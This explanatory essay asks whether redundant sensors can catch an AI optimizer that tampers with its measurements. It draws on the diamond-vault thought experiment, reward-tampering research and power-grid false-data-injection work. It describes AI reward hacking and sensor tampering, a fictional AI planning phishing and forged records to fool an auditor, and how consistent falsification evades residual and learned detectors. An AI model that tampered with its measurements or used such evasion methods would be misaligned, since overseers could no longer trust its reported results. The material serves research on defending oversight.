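# Redundant sensors and whether a capable optimizer can falsify every measurement consistently

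## Why several sensors might be harder to fool than one

People who train or deploy an AI system usually judge it by measurements. They might use a test suite to check that code is correct, a meter to check that electricity was delivered, or a camera to check that an object is still where its owner left it. A system that looks for whatever scores well on these measurements can either do the task or alter the measurements to look as if it had. One proposal for catching such tampering is redundancy, which means taking more measurements than the question needs and comparing them. Researchers disagree about how well this works against a capable system.

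Frontier coding models have already collected reward without accomplishing the task, so the coding benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs each model's code under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. This defence protects a single measurement, while redundancy is meant for situations in which nobody can protect any one measurement perfectly.

### The diamond vault

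*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, gives the standard illustration. The Alignment Research Center, a group working on the theory of AI safety, published it in December 2021. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. Humans rate predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage rates best. Humans can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated, so the owner can judge them only by the footage.

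Nothing in this procedure refers to the diamond itself, so a sequence can rate well whether it ends with the thief shut out and the diamond on its pedestal or with the diamond gone and a photograph of it in front of the lens. If the second kind of sequence is easier to find, the search will settle on it.

If the owner adds a scale under the pedestal and a second camera on the opposite wall, the photograph still fools the first camera, but the scale reads zero and the second camera shows an empty pedestal. By comparing the three, the owner can tell that something is wrong without understanding any step of the plan. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this with many cameras watching one another, and they count a human who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor.

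The *outcome* is the fact the owner cares about, in this case whether the diamond is in the vault. A *channel* is one route by which information about the outcome reaches the overseer, including everything the reading passes through, such as the lens, cable, recorder and screen. The *reward* is a score that a program computes from the readings, and an *optimizer* is a system that searches for, or learns, whatever actions score best. An optimizer need not wish to deceive. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum, so a robot that learns from reward will learn to stand there.

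*Tampering* means changing a channel's reading without making the corresponding change to the outcome. It is *partial falsification* if some channels' readings are false while others are accurate, and *complete falsification* if all channels indicate the same false outcome.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds a miniature vault out of short Python programs. The vault is a list that at first contains a "Diamond" object. Code snippets belonging to a protector and a robber alter the list, and then three sensors measure the greatest shine of anything in it, the greatest hardness, and whether the list contains the word "Diamond" when printed as text. Three yes-or-no readings can come out in eight ways, six of them mixed. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond but all three readings stay positive. The paper calls this a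 *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, in which all the readings are positive because the diamond is there. The robber's code keeps the hardness reading positive by putting in a rock as hard as a diamond, and it falsifies the other two readings by rewriting two functions. If any one of these three changes were missing, the readings would be mixed.

### What causes the readings

A causal diagram has an arrow from one thing to another wherever the first influences the second. Without tampering, arrows go from the outcome to every reading and from the readings to the reward. The readings agree because the outcome causes all of them. Tampering adds arrows that go from the optimizer's actions to the readings without passing through the outcome.

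*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single stream of observations. An agent moves around a small grid and earns reward for each diamond that appears in its view of a goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the camera lens. The view covers four tiles, so the agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

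The camera in such a case may be working perfectly, still showing whatever is in front of it. The taped picture breaks the relation between the image and the real diamonds, which the reward depended on. For the same reason, putting a glass replica on the pedestal counts as tampering even if nobody touched a sensor. The arrows show only what is possible, however. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that a diagram of this kind can rule out an incentive to tamper but can never establish one.

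With several sensors, it matters how many readings a single act of tampering can falsify. A photograph placed in front of one camera falsifies only that camera's reading, while a replica of the object with the right weight falsifies the readings of both cameras and the scale. Much of the disagreement about redundancy is over which of these is the better model of what a capable optimizer would do.

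### Noticing, locating, recovering

Comparison between channels can serve three aims, and they are not equally hard. Suppose the vault has two cameras and they disagree. The owner has noticed a problem but cannot say which camera is wrong, let alone whether the diamond is there. A third camera that sides with one of the two settles both questions, provided that at most one of the three is false. (In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for majority votes, given a cap on the number of false sources.)

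A sensor that is already trusted can replace the third camera. Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem with radiation detectors that other people have had access to. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) proposes running the same random sequence of settings on the detector in the field and on a reference unit that never left the inspectors' laboratory. Nobody could have tampered with the reference unit, so a suspicious mismatch suggests that someone tampered with the field detector. Two untampered units also differ slightly because of manufacture and wear, but in the study's tests the comparison could still detect representative tampering attempts.

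How much an overseer needs to learn from the sensors depends on the decision they have to make. If they only have to reject a plan or withhold a reward, it is enough to notice that something may be wrong, and they can apply a very conservative standard. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* imagines searching the recorded actions and observations for anything odd that could have been avoided. But an owner deciding whether to call the police needs to know the true state of the vault.

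### The hope

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, suggested under the heading "Multiple Rewards" that several reward functions together might be harder to hack than one. These could be different physical implementations of the same function, or different proxies for the same informal goal, and a designer could combine them by taking the average, the minimum or some quantile.

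The average, median and minimum of several sensor readings reward tampering differently. Suppose nine channels each give 1 for "diamond present" and 0 for "diamond absent", the diamond is gone, and an optimizer has falsified k of the channels. The average is k/9, so each falsified channel raises the reward by 1/9. The median stays at 0 until k reaches five, then jumps to 1. The minimum stays at 0 until all nine are falsified. This makes it the strictest rule but also the most fragile, since one broken sensor stuck at 0 removes the reward even when the diamond is present.

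A more general form of this hope does not depend on any particular formula. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes the hope that if the AI tampers with one sensor, there may be other sensors, perhaps ones left out of its training, that would show something fishy. The argument for this needs four premises.

1. The channels are independent, in that an action which falsifies one leaves the others reporting the outcome.
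2. Falsifying each further channel takes separate work and carries a separate risk of failure.
3. The overseer will notice a mismatch between channels and treat it as a sign of tampering.
4. With enough channels, falsifying all of them is harder than doing the task.
5. Therefore, an optimizer whose reward depends on all the channels does best by doing the task.

Premises 1 and 2 rely on multiplying probabilities. If each falsification succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then all n succeed with probability pⁿ. With ten sensors, the chance of fooling all of them is about one in a thousand at p = 0.5, but 35% at p = 0.9. So even with full independence, extra sensors give much less protection against an optimizer that seldom fails.

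Roger and colleagues describe an asymmetry relevant to premise 3. A failed attempt to protect the diamond tends to end with every sensor showing that it is gone, whereas a failed attempt to tamper may leave cameras showing different things, or footage that looks fake. They are tentative about this, and allow that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. How strongly a mismatch suggests tampering also depends on the task. In the Python vault it is strong evidence, because innocent actions rarely or never produce one. In another of their datasets, the measurements are test cases for a piece of code, and a buggy program will often pass some tests and fail others without any tampering.

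Premise 4 has some intuitive support from human affairs. The Alignment Research Center remarks in its discussion of distinguishing mechanisms that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace. AI systems could also help design the sensors and search for their weaknesses, so human engineers would not have to outthink the optimizer alone.

### The reply

Critics of the hope can accept that the argument is valid and still reject its conclusion, because each premise is open to denial.

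1. Channels that look separate often have something in common. The glass replica exploits the fact that both cameras and the scale respond to whatever is on the pedestal, and readings from any number of sensors may end up in one database.
2. One action may therefore do the work of many. The Python vault includes actions that swap the entire vault for a counterfeit with similar properties, which makes separate tricks for shine, hardness and text unnecessary.
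3. The overseer can notice only a mismatch that exists, and complete falsification leaves none.
4. The task may be harder than the deception, however many channels there are.

The first two denials are partly matters of engineering, and someone who builds the channels carefully can contest them case by case. Under the third, comparing channels still catches partial falsification, but a capable optimizer would have little reason to stop there if it gets no reward unless every channel looks good.

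The fourth denial is easy to overlook. One dataset from Roger and colleagues consists of stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about an AI with a profit target and an auditor who will check the result. In one story the target is $5 billion in two months. The fictional AI finds this too difficult and plans a counterfeit bank website, a phishing email to the auditor and a network of invented transaction records. The story is not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates the comparison in premise 4 between the difficulty of doing the task and the difficulty of faking the measurements. A number of channels that is enough for an easy task may be far too few for a hard one, and people most want help with hard tasks.

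Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they are unwilling to rely on them. They want methods that hold up in the worst case, and they regard redundancy's success against sophisticated systems, if it works at all, as at best an empirical contingency. An engineer who only wants to make tampering rarer over the next few years could reasonably accept that. They also see something dangerous and unstable in having to add more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it, and this objection would stand even if all four premises were true.

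Redundant measurements may not be possible for every task. Redwood Research, the group behind the Python vault, gives the example of a power plant in *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, its post announcing the datasets. Whether the plant generated electricity soon has effects in many places, so an AI that hacked the meters, or quietly bought power and resold it, would have to hide a lot of evidence. One reader objected that nobody can construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Redwood concedes this for some work. If humans can recognise good AI alignment research only once they have a full solution, an AI could avoid producing good research without tampering with any measurements.

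## How comparing sensors exposes faults and partial tampering

Where a task allows redundant measurements, the overseer needs a rule for comparing them. Even good sensors never agree exactly, so the rule has to tell ordinary noise from a mismatch too large for noise to explain. Control engineers have long used such rules to find broken parts. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) describes the traditional approach, which is to compare the readings with a mathematical model of the system and analyse the gap, called the *residual*.

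### The residual test

Suppose m sensors measure a system whose state consists of n unknown numbers. The simplest model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state. H is a known matrix that gives what each sensor would read in each state if it were perfect, and e is the list of errors in the readings. In normal operation e is only noise, and the engineer knows its typical size, σ, from calibration. Falsifying a sensor adds a further error to that sensor's entry in e.

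The comparison then takes four steps.

1. Estimate the state from all the readings together. The least-squares estimate is the state that makes the sum of the squared gaps between z and Hx as small as possible. If all the sensors are equally noisy, it is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz.
2. Compute the residual, r = z − Hx̂.
3. Divide each entry of the residual by σ, square it, and add up the results to get a single test value, J = Σ(rᵢ/σ)².
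4. Raise an alarm if J is above a threshold.

If the noise is independent between sensors and follows a bell curve, J has a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, and standard tables give the threshold. Estimating the n unknowns in the state uses up n of the m degrees of freedom. With as many unknowns as sensors, the estimate usually fits any readings perfectly, so J is always zero and can't reveal a fault.

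For example, suppose a tank has a true level of 10 and three gauges, each with noise of 0.1. There is one unknown, so H is a column of three ones, the least-squares estimate is the average, and J has two degrees of freedom. Noise alone pushes J above 5.99 5% of the time, so 5.99 can serve as the threshold.

| Gauges falsified | Readings | Estimated level | Test value J | Level on which two gauges agree |
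|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 2 | about 10 |
| Third | 10.1, 9.9, 14.0 | 11.3 | 1,069 | about 10 |
| Second and third | 10.1, 13.9, 14.0 | 12.7 | 989 | about 14 |

In the second row, the estimate of 11.3 matches none of the gauges. The false reading has shifted the average towards it, so the two accurate gauges have residuals of about −1.2 and −1.4, more than ten times the noise. A large residual at one gauge is therefore weak evidence that its reading is false.

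The threshold determines how large a falsification can be without being detected. Starting from the readings in the first row, someone could raise the third gauge by 0.24 without setting off the alarm, which would move the estimated level by 0.08. At this threshold, an overseer who runs the test once a minute on gauges that no one has tampered with will get about 72 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 13.8 cuts them to one or two a day, but then someone could raise the third gauge by 0.42 without setting off the alarm.

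### Which gauge is wrong?

To find the false gauge, the engineer can drop one gauge at a time and repeat the test on the remaining pair. A pair leaves one degree of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 3.8. When only the third gauge is false, the pair made up of the first two gives a test value of 2 and passes, while the other two pairs give about 760 and 840 and fail. So the third gauge is the one that disagrees with the others, and the level is about 10.

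When the second and third gauges are both false, the procedure still gives a clear answer, but it is wrong. The pair of false gauges passes with a test value of 0.5, while both pairs that include the honest gauge score above 700. A majority vote and the median both pick 14. The original alarm still correctly indicated a problem with the gauges, so an overseer who only needed to withhold a reward could have stopped at the alarm.

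In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues apply the same kind of search to systems whose state changes over time. They replace the average with a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates an estimate as each new reading arrives, and they check the residuals over a long window so that noise averages out. In one simulation, they corrupted two of five sensors with random signals and ran ten filters, one for each possible set of three sensors. Only the set with no corrupted sensors passed.

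The number of sets to try grows quickly. With fifteen sensors, of which five may be false, there are 3,003 sets of ten. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of the absolute residuals instead of looking for the smallest set of false sensors. A computer can do this efficiently, but the shortcut works only under a stricter condition. For the tank, it means taking the median.

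### The 2q condition

Fawzi and colleagues determine exactly how many false sensors any such method can withstand in a linear system without noise. They limit only the number of sensors affected, q, and let the false readings have any size and follow any pattern. They count tampering with the link between a sensor and the receiver as tampering with the sensor, so their result applies to whole channels.

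The state can be recovered despite false readings from any q sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

Let d be the difference between two states, and let supp(Hd) be the set of sensors whose readings would change if the state changed by d. The condition is that |supp(Hd)| > 2q for every nonzero d. If the state evolves over time, the set includes every sensor whose reading would change at any step in the window. Watching for more than n steps adds no sensors to the set.

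To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some difference d shows up in at most 2q sensors. Those sensors can be split into two groups, A and B, with at most q in each. If the true state is x, an attacker can make the sensors in A read as they would if the state were x + d. The sensors in B still give the correct readings for x, and all the others read the same in either state. The overseer then has two explanations for the data. Either the state is x and group A is false, or the state is x + d and group B is false. Neither explanation needs more than q false sensors, so no method of analysis can determine which is correct.

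The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different states both fit the same readings, each with at most q false sensors. Any sensor that is correct under both explanations must read the same in both states. The two states can then give different readings only on sensors that are false under at least one explanation, and there are at most 2q of those. If any two different states give different readings on more than 2q sensors, only one state can fit.

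Noticing a mismatch is easier, because the overseer does not have to decide between explanations. To escape notice, an attacker has to make all the readings fit some false state, so it must alter every sensor that would read differently in that state than in the true one. If any two states give different readings on more than q sensors, an attacker who falsifies only q sensors always leaves at least one unaltered reading that contradicts the false state.

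A change in the tank's level shows up in all three gauges. Since 3 is more than 2 × 1 but less than 2 × 2, the overseer can recover the level if one gauge is false but not if two are. Two false gauges still cause a mismatch, because 3 is more than 2, but raising all three readings by 4 would bring the test value back down to 2. Mishra and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes, which protect messages against garbled symbols, and to non-linear systems without noise. The two-explanations argument doesn't depend on linearity, so it also works for yes-or-no questions such as whether a diamond is in a vault.

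No system can correct errors in half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can correct errors in any smaller number if the overseer watches for long enough, but the exceptions include some ordinary machines. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) simulates a vehicle with eight sensors, two for position and two for velocity along each of two axes. A velocity reading is the same wherever the vehicle started, so a difference in position along one axis shows up in only two of the eight sensors. If one of those two is false, the overseer can notice the conflict but cannot tell which sensor is right, even though the other seven are correct. The total number of sensors is therefore of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which ones respond to the quantity they care about.

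### Beyond the condition

Tan and colleagues also ask what an overseer can do when the condition fails. In simulation, they falsified three of the eight sensors so that the readings matched an invented starting state. The estimator returned four possible starting states, including the true one, with no way to tell which was true. Their controller then chose only actions that were safe in all four cases, and the vehicle stayed inside its permitted area. So an overseer who cannot find the true state may still be able to act well, provided the list of candidates is short and some action suits all of them.

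In a follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) describe how many candidate states there can be when up to q sensors are false. If every difference between two states shows up in more than 2q sensors, there is one candidate. If every difference shows up in more than q sensors, the number of candidates is finite. Otherwise, it can be infinite.

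They also correct the voting rule for the middle case, in which the candidate with the most votes may be the attacker's. Each sensor votes for the state it implies, and if c sensors can vote, the overseer keeps every candidate with at least c − q votes, because the honest sensors alone will give the true state that many. For the tank with two false gauges, c − q is 1, so both 10 and 14 stay on the list. (In the full method, the sensors vote on separate components of the state, and the overseer then checks which combinations are consistent.)

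Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the earlier conditions are too conservative and that the state can be recovered even when more than half of the sensors are false. In one method, Liu computes the state from many small subsets of sensors and looks for an answer that repeats. In an example with six sensors, four of them false, Liu computes the state from each sensor separately. The two correct sensors give the same answer and the four false ones give four different answers, so the repeated answer is the true one.

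Liu's method works here because the false readings are uncoordinated. By Liu's theorem, the method fails if enough of the wrong answers coincide, which Liu considers very hard for an attacker to arrange. The attacker would have to know the system's equations, solve for suitable false readings and control the right sensors at the right times. But Fawzi and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, want guarantees that hold for any false readings. If the four false sensors in Liu's example had all matched one invented state, that state would have had four votes to the true state's two. The 2q condition therefore still holds in the worst case. Liu's work shows that a minority of correct sensors can be enough to recover the true state when the tampering is clumsy or the faults are unrelated.

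In the diamond vault, the AI that might falsify the sensors also operates the actuators. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where up to r actuators and s sensors are false, so the overseer cannot be sure which commands the system really received. The overseer can recover the state if and only if the readings still determine it after the overseer discards any 2s sensors and treats the commands to any 2r actuators as unknown. The false sensors must be a minority, but in some systems the overseer can recover the state even if every actuator is false.

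### Rewards that cannot be cross-checked

A learning agent can face the same problem without an attacker. In the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent moves between states and observes a reward in each. In a *corrupt* state, such as a shower that short-circuits a robot's sensor, the observed reward can differ from the true one. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

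If corruption is unlimited, an agent can't learn from its observations what states are truly worth. For any world where a state's true value is r, between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world where its value is 1 − r and corruption produces exactly the same observations. The agent will act the same way in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst regret any agent could have.

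Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve this by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct environments that ought to be easy, where the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most states have a decent reward, and at most two are corrupt. In these environments, even an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise only the true reward can settle permanently in a corrupt state. With ten states that might be corrupt, its average loss approaches 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1.

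An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state shows a high reward, no other observation can contradict it. A difference in one state's true reward shows up in only one reading. The 2q condition requires it to show up in more than 2q readings, so the condition is met only when q is zero.

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. Suppose an ordinary agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, since either observation might be corrupt. A decoupled agent gets a report on both states from each state. If both reports are "0 and 1", the agent knows they are true, because any other answer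 would require both states to be corrupt. If the reports differ, it knows only that one of them is false.

For a guarantee that covers every case, the agent must be able to reach all the states, and each state's reward must be observable either

- from at least one state that is known to be safe from corruption, or
- from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones.

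Under this condition, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. In the first case it trusts the safe state, and in the second it takes a majority vote. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent that identifies some corrupt states can exclude them and learn the rewards under a slightly weaker condition.

Whether real feedback meets the condition depends on where it is available. Once a robot is back in the laboratory, a human can carefully evaluate what it did in the shower, which satisfies the first requirement if the laboratory is safe. Stories that convey human values could satisfy the second, because an agent can read them almost anywhere and they can describe almost any situation. Watching what a human does next is less promising, since it mostly reveals the value of states close to the current one, and there may be too few of those to outnumber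 the corrupt ones.

Everitt and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for agents with no cross-checks. The agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The agent therefore gives up little reward for this protection if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

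Later work kept decoupling but dropped the requirement that some source of feedback be safe. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, study agents that can influence every feedback mechanism. They combine decoupled feedback with approval of the agent's actions, and prove that for what they call a natural class of corruption functions, this removes the incentive to tamper.

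### Where does the cap come from?

Uesato and colleagues restrict the form that corruption can take, while the other guarantees limit the number of false sensors, false actuators or corrupt states. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues make such a limit their first formal assumption, but let the attacker change the affected signals in any way. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of false sensors stays fixed while the overseer collects data, arguing that taking control of a new one is slow. This seems reasonable for an intruder who has to reach the sensors one at a time.

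But an overseer cannot infer the cap from the readings alone. Suppose the three gauges show 10.1, 13.9 and 14.0. An overseer who is sure that at most one gauge is false should conclude that the level is about 14. If two might be false, the level could be about 10 or about 14, and if all three might be, it could be anything. The overseer therefore has to base the cap on what they know about the gauges and about whoever might tamper with them.

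## Why a consistent falsification passes every comparison

An overseer who cannot limit how many sensors are false has to consider tampering that leaves no mismatch. Suppose the diamond is gone, but every sensor shows exactly what it would have shown with the diamond on its pedestal. Any method of comparison, whether a residual test, a majority vote or a neural network, gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same readings. A method that accepts these readings when the diamond is there will therefore also accept them when it is gone.

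When sensors are noisy, a falsification is fully consistent only if a fake and a real success produce any given set of readings with the same probability. Every test of the readings then raises an alarm equally often for both, so an overseer who catches 90% of the fakes also rejects 90% of the real successes. The readings also give the overseer no reason to revise the odds. If they thought a real success was four times as likely as a fake before seeing the readings, they should still think so afterwards.

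The argument applies only to the information included in the comparison. If readings from a new sensor or a record of the optimizer's commands would differ between the two cases, an overseer who includes them may be able to tell the cases apart. The argument also doesn't show that anyone can achieve a perfect match. Power grid researchers have worked out when a perfect match is possible and how many sensors someone would have to falsify.

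### Adding a false change to the readings

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied the linear model z = Hx + e. Suppose someone adds a list of numbers, a, to the readings. Liu and colleagues proved that the residual stays exactly the same if

a = Hc

for some change in the state, c. The list Hc contains the changes that the sensors would show if the state really had changed by c.

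To see why, write K for the matrix (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ, which turns readings into the least-squares estimate. Multiplying out gives KH = I, the identity matrix. Then:

Falsified readings: z′ = z + Hc

New estimate: x̂′ = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

New residual: z′ − Hx̂′ = z + Hc − Hx̂ − Hc = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, but the residual does not change. The test value J depends only on the residual, so changing the threshold makes no difference. Dropping sensors and repeating the test does not help either, because the same three lines apply to any subset that still determines the state.

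In the tank, c = 4 means adding 4 to every gauge reading. The readings become 14.1, 13.9 and 14.0. The estimated level rises from 10 to 14, but the test value stays at 2. A tank filled to 14 would give the same three readings if the noise were the same. A hundred more gauges would not expose the falsification if their readings also rose by 4.

Power engineers had known for decades that residuals cannot reveal certain errors. They had also developed methods for handling bad measurements that interact with one another. Liu and colleagues pointed out that all these methods check the size of the residual, so they also miss deliberate falsification that leaves the residual unchanged.

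### Ten meters out of 1,122

In this model, the state of a grid is the phase angle of the voltage at each junction. Differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line, so operators can estimate the angles from power meters. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated falsification on standard test grids with 9 to 300 junctions. The largest grid has 1,122 meters, nearly four for each unknown angle.

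Falsifying one chosen angle in the largest grid without changing the residual usually required altering only 10 of the 1,122 meters. No angle required more than 27, as long as the other estimates could also change. If any angle would do, altering four meters was enough.

The numbers are so small because each angle affects only nearby meters. These grids have one meter at each junction and one at each end of every line. A false angle at a junction with d lines must show up in the junction's own meter, the 2d meters on its lines, and the meters at the d neighbouring junctions. That makes 3d + 1 meters, or 4 for a junction with one line and 10 for a junction with three. The other meters would read the same whether the angle was true or false, so their readings are already consistent with the false state.

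A larger grid has more meters, but no more of them respond to any particular angle. In all the test grids, the median number of meters needed to falsify one angle without changing the other estimates was around 10. The total number of sensors therefore overstates how well any one fact is protected, and does so more in larger systems.

When Liu and colleagues picked meters at random, a consistent falsification was almost never possible with fewer than 10% of them. With 30%, it was possible about 60% of the time in the largest grid. So a hundred meters picked at random would almost never be enough, although four well-chosen ones are. An engineer who tests a system only against random failures could easily conclude that consistent falsification is much harder than it is.

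### Counting the sensors that guard each fact

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson (2010), in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, proposed a better measure than the total. The *security index* of a reading is the smallest number of readings, including itself, that someone must falsify in order to change it without changing the residual. In symbols, the index of reading k is

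αₖ = min ‖Hc‖₀ over all c with (Hc)ₖ = 1

where ‖Hc‖₀ is the number of entries in Hc that are not zero.

Their small example has four junctions and five meters. Lines connect junction 1 to junctions 2 and 3, and junction 2 to junction 4.

| Reading | Security index | Smallest set of readings to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Power entering the grid at junction 1 | 2 | This reading and the flow from 1 to 3 |
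| Flow from 1 to 2, measured at junction 1 | 3 | Both measurements of this flow and the power entering at junction 1 |
| Flow from 1 to 2, measured at junction 2 | 3 | The same three readings |
| Flow from 2 to 4 | 1 | This reading alone |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | 2 | This reading and the power entering at junction 1 |

The grid has two more meters than it needs to determine its three unknown angles, but no other reading can contradict a false value for the flow from 2 to 4.

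Sandberg and colleagues show that counting the readings that contribute to an estimate, as engineers often do, can be a misleading way to judge redundancy. The estimate of the power entering at junction 1 draws on four readings, but someone could falsify it by changing two. They also examined a 14-junction grid with 54 meters, more than such a grid would normally have. With the extra meters, a falsification had to change the readings by larger amounts but could still involve relatively few meters.

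The exact index is generally hard to compute for a large system, but counting the meters that respond to a single angle gives a simple upper bound. In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg (2010) found that this bound was almost always exact in grids of 14 and 118 junctions.

*Linear system security* (2017) calls the lowest index in a system the security index of the whole system, and the 2q condition compares this index with 2q. An index for each fact is more useful to an overseer who cares about some facts more than others, because one poorly guarded but unimportant reading can lower the whole system's index.

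Computing an index requires a model of how every reading depends on the state. Power engineers have such a model, but the owner of a diamond vault probably doesn't. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) partly addresses this problem by using recorded data when the exact model is unavailable. It counts the actuators an attacker would need as well as the unprotected sensors.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

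In their 2011 paper, Liu and colleagues concluded that such attacks pose no immediate threat to the power grid. An attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. They would also have to alter the right meters, many of which are behind physical barriers, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also a simplification that becomes inaccurate for large grids.

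An attacker who knows part of a grid's layout can be easier to catch than one who knows none of it. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who could make varying amounts of their falsification consistent. Those in the middle of the range were the easiest to catch, because they changed many readings and left large mismatches. The residual returned to normal only when the attacker knew the whole layout.

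This limit may protect a diamond vault less well than a power grid. If the vault AI's predictor is accurate, a search for good-looking footage can find consistent falsifications even if no one gives the AI a diagram of the sensors.

### Nonlinear models and trained detectors

A more realistic model of a grid replaces Hx with a nonlinear function, h(x). A falsification designed for the linear model then usually leaves a mismatch. But an attacker who knows the nonlinear model can pick a false state x′ and add h(x′) − h(x) to the readings, which gives

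z′ = h(x) + e + h(x′) − h(x) = h(x′) + e

These are the readings that x′ would have produced with the same noise. The attacker needs to know more than in the linear case, because the addition now depends on the true state.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns. The falsification moved one estimated angle by 4 degrees, and the average test value was 43.6 both with and without it. An overseer using the test values to separate falsified cases from honest ones would have done about as well by guessing at random.

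Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, explain geometrically why a consistent falsification passes the residual test. The test measures how far the reported readings are from the set of all readings that some state of the grid could produce without noise, so it cannot catch a falsification that stays close to that set. The same limit applies to detectors that learn the set from data and measure distance from it, and it holds however the attacker found the false readings.

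In one experiment, Hoque and colleagues gave a trained detector both the residuals and network traffic data. As predicted, it caught nearly all of the careless changes to readings but flagged 6% of the consistent falsifications, the same as its false alarm rate on honest readings.

A detector can do better if it learns from the readings themselves which states are normal. Consistent readings match some possible state, but that state may be unusual. When Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on raw readings, it scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They then searched for consistent falsifications that this detector would miss, and its score fell to 0.33. In a harder test where some lines had no meters, the search cut the share of falsifications caught to 26%. Training on examples of this kind raised that share to 53%.

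Hoque and colleagues also built a test that measures how far the estimated state is from the states seen in normal operation. In the simulated grid with 27 unknowns, normal states varied mainly along six dimensions, so a false value for a single angle tended to stand out. This test caught every falsification in the main comparison, while a test for sudden changes caught only 10% of the most gradual ones. In a larger grid with 118 junctions, the test for unusual states caught 48% of the most gradual falsifications and the test for sudden changes caught 14%. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a false state can escape the test for unusual states if it looks normal.

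An optimizer rewarded for keeping a diamond safe in a vault would make the sensors show the diamond on its pedestal, as they do on any ordinary day. A detector trained on past readings would have no basis for flagging those readings as unusual. With a harder task, such as making $5 billion in two months, a falsified result would look unusual, but so would a real success.

A forger may also get the noise wrong. If all three tank gauges read exactly 14.00, the test value is 0, whereas genuine noise gives a value below 0.01 only about once in 200. An overseer could therefore set a lower threshold as well as an upper one. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for missing noise in falsifications generated by neural networks. The check fails against a forger who adds 4 to each genuine reading, because the natural noise is still there.

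### Protecting enough sensors to determine the state

The most dependable defence in this literature is to protect some sensors from tampering. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) proves that protecting a *basic* set of measurements, meaning a smallest set that determines the whole state, is necessary and sufficient for detecting falsifications of the form a = Hc.

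Let H_P contain only the rows of H for the protected sensors. A consistent falsification adds Hc to the readings, so it leaves the protected sensors unchanged only if H_P c = 0. If the protected readings determine the state, the only solution is c = 0, so any consistent falsification must change a protected reading. If they do not determine the state, some nonzero c also satisfies the equation, and someone who can alter all the unprotected sensors can add Hc without changing the residual.

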